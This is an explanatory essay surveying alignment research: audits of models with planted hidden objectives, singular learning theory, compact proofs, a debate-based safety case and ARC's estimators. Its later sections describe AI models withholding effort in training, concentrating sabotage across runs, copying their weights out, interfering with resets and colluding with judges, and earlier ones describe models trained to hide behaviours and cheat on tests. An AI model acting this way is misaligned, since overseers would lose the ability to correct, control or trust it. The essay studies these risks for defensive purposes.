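A hidden objective may affect a model's behaviour in many situations without any single trigger. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The teams' methods included analysing the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can often recognise. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also mentions a similar exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

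Human teams can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Each behaviour was planted once by training on sample conversations and once by training on documents describing it. Two methods of training these models not to confess then gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

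The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This black-box tool used another AI model to write many opening passages for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to investigate, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One white-box tool meant to make the target more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, because the target often produced false confessions.

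Individual cases show why access to the weights helped so little. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which revealed features related to regulation. With each of two black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The autoencoders revealed features related to programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding relevant evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it.

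These success rates may be too optimistic for behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a harmful aim that developed throughout training might be more spread out. None of their tools works by deducing from the weights how often a behaviour occurs, so the results don't count directly against ARC's approach. An estimator that did this would need a catastrophe detector, but unlike the investigator, it wouldn't need a correct guess about what the model was hiding. Nobody has yet built one that works on a model of this size.

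## What do other theories say about how trained networks generalise?

People outside ARC are also trying to work out from a network's weights how it will behave on untested inputs. Researchers in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, try to predict which of many possible solutions a network will learn from its data. Others write compact proofs, which use an understanding of how a trained network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy.

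### Different weights that fit the same data

Suppose developers train a tiny model to score an AI assistant's answers. For each answer it receives two numbers, h for how helpful the answer is and a for how much readers approve of it, and it returns

w₁ × h + w₂ × a.

In the training data, readers approve of exactly the helpful answers, so h and a are always equal, and the correct score equals both. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then fits the data perfectly, and no test on similar data can distinguish between these pairs. After a distribution shift, the model scores an answer that readers like but that doesn't help them, so h = 0 and a = 1. The weights (1, 0) give this answer a score of 0, and the weights (0, 1) give it 1.

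In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that large networks have the same problem. Many weight settings reach a low loss, and some of them solve the task in quite different ways. Classical statistics usually assumes that the data single out one setting. Models for which this assumption fails, including neural networks, are called singular.

### Accuracy against simplicity

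Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well that setting fits the data, rather than choosing a single setting. The probability of a region is the total for all the settings in it, so a large region of good settings can be more probable than a small region of slightly better ones.

The size of a region around a minimum is the volume of nearby settings with a loss within ε of the lowest. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the local version, which applies to any single minimum. In the scoring model, the low-loss settings form a strip along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the data fixed both weights, these settings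 would form a patch with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. A solution that depends on many weights being exactly right has a high λ, so researchers use λ as a measure of effective complexity.

After n examples, most of a region's probability belongs to settings within about 1/n of its lowest loss L. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and the data multiply their probability by about e^(−nL). Multiplying these two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy,

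F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where the logarithm is the natural one. The region with the lower free energy is more probable. Suppose an accurate but complex solution has L = 0.100 and λ = 50, while a simpler one has L = 0.101 and λ = 10.

| Examples | F of the complex solution | F of the simple solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,215 | Simple |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 | Tied |
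| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 101,138 | Complex |

Bayesian learning gives the simpler solution a higher probability until there are about 530,000 examples, even though that solution is always less accurate. The 530,000 figure is approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

### Why a simpler solution might be misaligned

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that developers align models mainly by shaping their training data, whether through human feedback, selected conversations or a written constitution. Following human values may require many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that usually gives the same result could be much simpler. Even if aligned behaviour is the single best solution for the data, a model trained on limited data may learn the shortcut instead.

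In the worked example, the loss gap of 0.001 could come from one example in 1,000 on which the shortcut's loss is higher by 1. By the time the two solutions tie, the learner has seen about 530 examples that expose the shortcut. If only one example in a million exposed it, the solutions would tie after about 820 million examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone tends to trade some performance for lower complexity, which could make the problem worse. They also worry that a model might learn some real patterns too well. For example, a superhuman system that learned how poor human decisions are compared with its own might sideline people without openly contradicting them.

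The mathematics, offered as a proof of concept, shows that a learner can favour a misaligned solution even when the training data are faultless, but the argument depends on the aligned solution being more complex. That is plausible for a long list of moral rules but less clear for honesty, since a model that deceives people selectively has to keep track of when to do so.

### Measuring complexity near trained weights

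Mathematicians have worked out λ, or upper bounds on it, for a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks and several three-layer ones. For other networks, researchers use Lau and colleagues' estimator, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

1. Start from the trained weights and record their loss.
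2. Change the weights in many small steps. Each step combines a move towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point.
3. Average the loss over all the settings visited, and calculate

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights).

For n = 100,000, the first factor is about 8,700. If the loss is on average 0.00115 higher at the nearby settings, λ is about 10. If it is 0.00576 higher, λ is about 50. The result can depend on the step size and the strength of the pull, so it is safer to compare networks measured in the same way than to rely on the absolute values. Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory, says it has scaled techniques derived from the theory to models with billions of parameters.

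Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) that tested whether ordinary training shows the predicted change of preference. Carroll's team trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on linear regression. Each prompt contained examples of a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next value. It could do this by fitting a rule to the examples, which also works for new rules, or by memorising the rules used in training. The networks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later ended at the memorising one. The formula predicts this order as data accumulate, if more training steps act like more examples.

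The simpler solution here would also cope better with unfamiliar rules, whereas in the alignment argument the simpler solution is the dangerous one. We therefore can't tell whether a low λ is good or bad without knowing what the solution does.

*Patterning* (2026) describes a possible use of the theory. Among algorithms with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest λ, so developers who knew how training data affect λ might be able to choose data that favour the algorithm they want.

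### Objections to the theory

Ordinary training is not Bayesian, because it follows one path from one random starting point and need not end in the most probable region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but hypothesise that training favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning would, with n growing as training continues. The regression experiment supports the hypothesis in one small setting. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which researchers treat the weights around a trained network as a small Bayesian model, and cites a series of studies in which this proved useful. This approach describes the region where training ended but doesn't explain why training went there.

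λ also doesn't identify the behaviour a network has learned. In the scoring model, λ is 1/2 both at (1, 0), which rewards helpfulness, and at (0, 1), which rewards approval. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Watanabe's related point that checking a singular model's weights can't establish whether it has learned what its designer intended, because those weights are not uniquely determined.

The basic theory also assumes that training examples arrive independently, but in reinforcement learning the system's actions affect the data it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this problem as unfinished work. It matters because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

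### Proving how accurate a network is

Compact proofs start from one particular trained network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project funded by ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

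The researchers could prove this figure by running a network on every list, which takes about a minute and a half, but this method doesn't scale to longer lists. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross estimates that lists of 20 numbers would take about as much computation as training GPT-4. Running the network on half of the lists takes half the computation, but it can guarantee an accuracy of at most 50%, because the network might be wrong on all the others. To guarantee a higher accuracy with the same computation, a proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

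Gross and colleagues found that the network uses a simple mechanism. Its attention, which sets how much each number in the list counts, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The network then copies the number with the most weight. If a list contains 40 and 35, for instance, 40 gets nearly 500 times as much weight as 35.

Their proofs have two parts. A program takes a network's weights and calculates a lower limit on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument shows that this limit is valid for any weights whatever. A mistaken understanding of the network can therefore make the limit uselessly low, but can't make it false. (ARC's estimators, by contrast, may rely on advice that they don't check.)

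One proof uses the fact that the network mixes the contributions of the numbers it reads. In the list 12, 40, 7, 25, the numbers 12 and 7 together can't push the network's output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check lists such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. A shorter proof avoids checking even these lists one by one by grouping all sufficiently small numbers and assuming the worst case for the group.

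| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Lists of at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding a network can strengthen a proof about it. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. When y is 0 the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 1 they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. If the researchers know that the second part depends mainly on y, they can add its average for each y to the first part before taking the worst case, and the guarantee rises to 10. In the transformers, this refinement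 doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were stronger when the researchers' simplified picture was closer to the real network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network. Gross told Filan that he had started out wanting proofs about networks, but the project had shifted towards this use because proofs are so hard to get.

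### What a failed proof can reveal

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. If the idealised network scores the right answer above every other by more than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

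An explanation from earlier work guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The researchers' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100, and took about a third as long as running every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many did not work as the explanation said. They might not have noticed this without the failed proofs, because all of the networks had shown the features that earlier researchers reported. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation than a good one is for it, because, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation may be sound and the proof too pessimistic.

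Even with a good explanation of a network, the error bound proved from its weights can be far above the actual error. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that its neurons act like thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. They proved from the weights that the relative error of this approximation is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the part of the network. The actual error was only 0.03 to 0.05. The proof assumes that the rectangles' errors all add up, but in the network many of them cancel.

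### Why noise blocks larger proofs

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is showing that small effects cancel out. The 10,000 small random effects described earlier typically total about 1 but could total 100. A statistician can use the typical total, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why the effects cancel, and there may be no shorter way to show that than adding them all up.

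Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, described the network's attention well. But the attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

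Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general rule for following an error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer),

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. Suppose K is 2 and every layer adds 0.001. The limit is about 1 after ten layers and more than 1,000 after twenty, even if the actual error hardly grows.

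The same paper also shows how to build these proofs from a crosscoder, so that people don't have to write each one by hand. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activations in all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. The proof is short if each feature can be followed through the model separately, so any interaction between features counts as an error. In a small language model that writes children's stories, these errors were too large for the proof to guarantee anything about the whole model, though the bounds for single layers were informative. After the crosscoder was trained to avoid interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance measured with all features, up from 10%.

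Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental barrier to larger proofs. His suggestions include retraining networks to suppress noise that does nothing, and rearranging them so that what works on average works systematically. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic arguments, in which one may assume that unrelated errors cancel.

### Inputs outside the distribution

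Singular learning theory predicts that Bayesian learning's expected extra loss on new examples from the training distribution is about λ/n, or 0.0005 for λ = 50 and n = 100,000. It gives no such figure for other inputs, because it defines λ by the loss on the training distribution. It can still predict which of two solutions the learner will favour. If researchers have separately worked out how each solution behaves on unfamiliar inputs, as they could for the regression rules, they can use this to predict the learner's behaviour on those inputs too.

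A compact proof guarantees a network's accuracy only on a distribution that someone has specified. The largest-number task includes every possible list, so a shift in distribution can only change how common each list is. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the network might be wrong on up to 4.7% of lists, or about 790,000. If no list becomes more than twice as common, the failure rate is at most 9.4%. If some lists become more than about 21 times as common, the 95.3% figure alone guarantees nothing. Gross says that researchers can usually apply the same proof strategy to a new distribution, because it covers groups of inputs one at a time, but that the guarantee may be much weaker. For a language model, they would first have to specify the distribution of text that people will enter.

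In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention without having to specify a distribution. The statements hold for every small change to one chosen input. For instance, a proof can show that the same words keep receiving the most attention. Such a proof covers inputs that no data set contains, but only those close to the chosen one.

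Gross and colleagues' method works for any formally defined score, so in principle developers could replace accuracy with the output of a catastrophe detector. But to prove that catastrophes occur less than once in a billion uses, they would have to rule them out on all but a billionth of the distribution. The best of the shortened proofs for the largest-number task leaves nearly a twentieth of the distribution unexplained.

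## What would a safety argument for a real system still need?

Theorems about debate and estimates from weights each cover part of the problem, but a developer who wants to deploy a system needs an argument that covers all of it. Engineers call a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had committed to writing safety cases for future models above certain levels of capability, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. The paper sketches what a safety case might look like if it rested on debate, and this sketch became the basis for the alignment section of UK AISI's research agenda. ARC's plan for training models against estimates from their weights is the most complete white-box counterpart.

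### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, and after a fixed time, such as 12 hours, it returns a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy discusses ideas with them but can't run code. The sketched safety argument covers only the copy in the datacentre, so the company would need separate arguments about the second copy and about coordination between the two.

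The company trains the model by debate and then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. While the model is in use, its share of wrong answers stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

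Buhl and colleagues say plainly that nobody can yet make this argument convincingly. They wrote the sketch to find out which evidence is missing.

### Holding back in training

Proofs about debate can show that good play exists. To show that training has found it, developers would first check that the debaters' rewards have stopped rising. But rewards also level off if the debaters get stuck, or if they deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it, which researchers call "exploration hacking".

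Suppose Bob could expose most faked experiments by asking Alice to repeat them with new data. If he never asks, training never rewards the request, and he doesn't learn to make it. Alice keeps winning with faked results, and the rewards level off just as they would under honest play. Since one model plays both sides, a model with aims of its own might also have a reason to challenge Alice less when it plays Bob.

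The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues prefer this goal to detecting a "scheming" model because it is better defined. It depends only on whether a better strategy was available, so it doesn't require a definition of scheming. They don't know how to get such a guarantee, but they list several ideas.

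One is to let a trusted model write many replies and keep the best. If the best of 100 replies beats Alice in 40% of debates and Bob wins only 25%, he is missing arguments that the trusted model can find. The comparison can't reveal arguments that the trusted model can't find. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back, although Bob could hold back too. Researchers could also train models to hold back on purpose and see which countermeasures work.

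Buhl and colleagues strongly expect developers to need new white-box techniques. Heuristic explanations might show whether training stopped because play was good or because exploration failed. Methods from singular learning theory might identify extra training data that would change the reward by a surprising amount, which would be a sign that the model was withholding good play.

The sketch treats exploration hacking as the main danger at this stage, but the researchers call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. Training might also get stuck at mediocre play. Their evidence that it wouldn't is weak, because the efficient algorithms they cite find equilibria only in games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that.

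### Whether good debates lead to true answers

Developers have no answer key for a superhuman model's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, in which every possible argument and counterargument is written out and a judge evaluates every branch. M would take far too many resources to run. Developers have to show in the safety case that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

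The theorems on obfuscated arguments address the comparison with M, but no theorem shows that M finds the truth, because that depends on people and on the subject. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising without being able to argue this step by step, and M would miss that knowledge. M could also accept a false conclusion if a word changes its meaning between branches. For example, Alice might argue that a method is "safe", meaning in one branch that it passed its tests and in another that it can't fail in use. A judge who sees only one small question at a time may approve both. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can expose the switch.

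During training, the judge would usually be a model that imitates human verdicts. The company therefore has to limit both people's systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating their verdicts. Trial debates on questions with known answers could help limit people's errors, though people may have different biases on questions that nobody can check. The judge model might also misreport human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The researchers suggest testing whether the model could deceive in this way, but doubt that this would work for very capable judges.

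Finally, training only gets close to the best play, so M's answers must survive small errors. Buhl and colleagues give no evidence for this either. The later protocol of Li and colleagues lets Bob measure an argument's sensitivity, but nobody knows how many research questions have arguments that would pass this test.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Even an honest model may behave differently once people use it for new tasks. To address this in the sketch, developers use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and use the results to retrain the model at regular intervals. This is reasonable only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next update.

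Let m be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. Ignoring constants, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most

m × k × √T + m × ε′ × T.

The first part covers the time it takes to correct the model, and the second covers errors that debate fails to catch. Suppose the model writes a million literature summaries, a wrong one wastes at most an hour of a researcher's time, developers retrain after every ten summaries, and ε′ is 1%. Each part comes to 10,000 hours, for a total of about 72 seconds per summary. A company could accept that, because one wrong summary among thousands hardly matters and the next update makes the same mistake less likely.

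Suppose the model can copy its own weights to a server outside the company. This is a high-stakes setting because a single act could be irreversible, as retraining the original model wouldn't bring the copy back. A 1% error rate would allow about ten such acts in 1,000 opportunities.

The datacentre is meant to keep the stakes low because, unless the agent escapes, it can affect the outside world only through what it sends out. Each finished paper also gets an extra check. A specially trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 10% chance of surviving one debate, three independent debates reduce this to 0.1%. But repeating the debate doesn't help when the paper relies on a mistake that the judge always makes, because the paper then passes all three.

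### From an error rate to sabotage

Buhl and colleagues don't know which errors debate would miss, so they assume every error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that sabotaging a research paper would require more bad actions than the model can take in one run.

Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 0.1%, and sabotaging a run takes Z = 10 errors. The model would make one error per run on average. If errors fell at random, the chance of ten or more in the same run would be about one in nine million. But a model sabotaging research would concentrate its errors in some of the runs. An average of 0.1% over 100 runs allows 100 errors, enough to sabotage ten runs. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors in every single run, which is harder to establish than a low average.

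The argument also needs the runs to be isolated. Otherwise the model could divide an act of sabotage among many runs, each with too few errors to raise concern. Resetting the datacentre should prevent this, but the model might interfere with the reset. Copies of one model might even coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do. Some sabotage may not require outright errors, since a paper might mislead using only true statements, like the selective evidence about the bridge.

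Developers would need to show that a model is isolated. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward. He argues that a model trying to take over a government would involve nothing conceptually new, only similar behaviour in smarter models. A datacentre with no outside connection would block an attack on another company, but a safety case would need evidence that there was no connection and that the runs couldn't leave messages for one another.

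The evidence for the whole argument is uneven:

| What the company must show | Theory | Experiments | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reaches good play | Proofs that good play exists; learning results for simplified games | Gains on reading and mathematics tasks | No guarantee against withheld play |
| Good play gives true answers | Proofs for robust arguments and a reliable judge | Mixed results for human and AI judges | No limit on judges' systematic errors |
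| Errors stay rare in use | A limit on total loss if developers keep retraining | None cited in the sketch | Doesn't cover irreversible acts |
| The setting tolerates the errors | A calculation from assumed error rates | None; experts would have to judge the threats | No proof of isolation or of the value of Z |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader objection to safety cases for AI. Alignment researchers mostly use them to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, because its datacentre and resets were chosen in response to particular threats. But much of the sketch's evidence would still come only after training.

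Buhl and colleagues make two suggestions for high-stakes settings, though they are far from confident in either. Developers could apply debate to a model's proposed actions before it carries one out, and choose among many proposals to reduce the remaining risk. Developers might also use methods for finding withheld play to find situations in which the model would behave badly, then train it on those.

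### ARC's pipeline

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to deal with high-stakes failures more directly by estimating how often they will occur. In his 2026 account for ARC, Winer describes a four-stage process. Developers monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, then turn that structure into advice for an estimator. They combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Catastrophe here includes indirect cases, such as the model sabotaging the training of a newer model that later seizes power.

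Winer lists five ingredients:

1. Estimators that work from the weights of many kinds of network.
2. Tools that detect structure during training and turn it into advice.
3. A way to handle real inputs, such as the requests that people send to a chatbot.
4. A definition of the behaviour to aim for.
5. Optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection.

Even a complete proof of the matching sampling principle would not be enough for a safety argument about rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and the estimator may use as much computation as 10,000 runs of the model. The principle then allows a typical error of about 3 in 10 million, which is 300 times the probability itself. ARC expects its estimators to do much better on trained networks, but that is a separate claim.

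### Inputs from the real world

Several objections in Matolcsi's series of critical posts, to which ARC itself has directed readers, concern inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, he imagines a model that acts catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 1 in 5,000, 25 million times higher. The correct answer depends on how people write, so no analysis of the model's weights can supply it.

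ARC accepts this and says the estimator only has to know as much about the world as the model does. Matolcsi replies that a model probably doesn't know how often odd prompts will provoke it, so an estimator that knows no more than the model couldn't usefully forecast such failures. A scheming model might have its own estimate of how often it will get a chance to act on its plans, but extracting that estimate would mean getting the model to reveal what it knows, which is the problem ARC started with. Matolcsi also admits that, after a year of trying, he never understood what ARC meant by what a model "knows".

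Another of his objections is about where explanation should stop. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words go together in its training data, and an estimator has to take this as a given fact about the world. But it might then also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which would hide the deception that ARC is looking for.

ARC's answer has become more definite since Matolcsi left. It now wants to explain everything inside the computation and learn from data only facts about the inputs, preferring the simplest facts that are sufficient. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the estimator would have no reason to treat it as basic. The distinction is sensible, but ARC hasn't yet tested it on a trained model.

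According to Winer, ARC has spent very little time on real inputs, though the problem now looks like a series of specific technical questions. Where a bell curve doesn't fit the inputs, researchers might treat them as the output of an image or text generator fed with random numbers. The generator would also be a trained network, so the estimator would need advice about the generator's structure too.

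Developers could use the estimate only as a number to reduce in training, so they wouldn't need to forecast real use. An automated attacker would look for input distributions with a high estimated risk, and training would lower the risk on each. Matolcsi finds this more promising, but he doubts that an attacker could describe realistic distributions without knowing any input that causes the failure. Some triggers would also be too rare to affect training. If a model fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the probability that a random guess would produce that trigger is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Developers would have to multiply the penalty for catastrophe by a similarly enormous number before it affected training.

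### Something to aim for

An estimator needs a defined quantity to estimate. Winer asks for a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, or how good the resulting state of the world is. The function may be too slow to use in practice. No short list of rules has captured what people value, so current proposals rely on someone's judgment instead. Under corrigibility, the system defers to what its user will decide later. Under indirect normativity, it follows its best guess about what an idealised version of the user would want.

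Winer prefers a modest version in which the system keeps the user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgment. This creates a technical problem. Suppose a system chooses someone's pension investments and is scored on whether that person approves ten years later. It can earn approval by investing well or by persuading the person that bad results were good. The definition has to reward only good investing, even though the person approves in both cases. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's work and expects it to be years before anyone can test solutions.

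Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC's most ambitious goals also doesn't cover deciding which behaviour counts as catastrophic. He defines those goals as finding explanations automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to real data, and producing estimates of the quality ARC wants.

### Joining the two plans

Each plan seems to offer something the other lacks. Debate needs white-box evidence that the players aren't holding back, and the estimators from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might provide it. ARC's plan needs a catastrophe detector that a smarter model can't easily fool. Neyman's scheme for ARC uses many copies of a language model as the detector. A debate could be used instead, with a model of human judgment deciding whether the output is dangerous.

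Neither connection has a worked-out theory. An estimator calculates an average over a stated distribution, such as Bob's average reward when he argues as he does now, but an exploration guarantee concerns the best strategy he isn't using. Before an estimator could help, someone would have to specify a distribution over the unused strategies, and a decisive counterargument might be only a tiny part of it.

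If debate is the detector, false alarms can hide the real risk. Suppose debates wrongly flag one harmless action in 1,000. The estimated risk of a perfectly safe model is then 0.001, and a real catastrophe rate of one in a billion would raise that estimate by only one part in a million. Repeating each debate helps if the errors are independent. When the right side wins 60% of debates, as in the doubly-efficient protocol, reducing the error to one in a billion takes roughly 1,000 debates per action. Repetition wouldn't remove the judge's systematic mistakes, and training would reward the model for finding them.

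Matolcsi doubts that a slow detector, even a perfect one, would help as much as ARC hopes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he compares a fast chess network with a program that searches every possible continuation. Both often choose the same move, but nothing in the network needs to correspond to a step of the search. An estimator would therefore have trouble explaining why the two agree, or predicting when the network will deliberately play badly. A debate that examines every step of an argument might differ just as much from the quick judgment of the model it checks.

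Buhl and colleagues also suggest a looser combination, in which a company presents several separate arguments for safety and accepts that each has flaws. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But a debate and an estimate that rely on the same model of human judgment could both be wrong for the same reason, which could raise that chance to as much as 20%.
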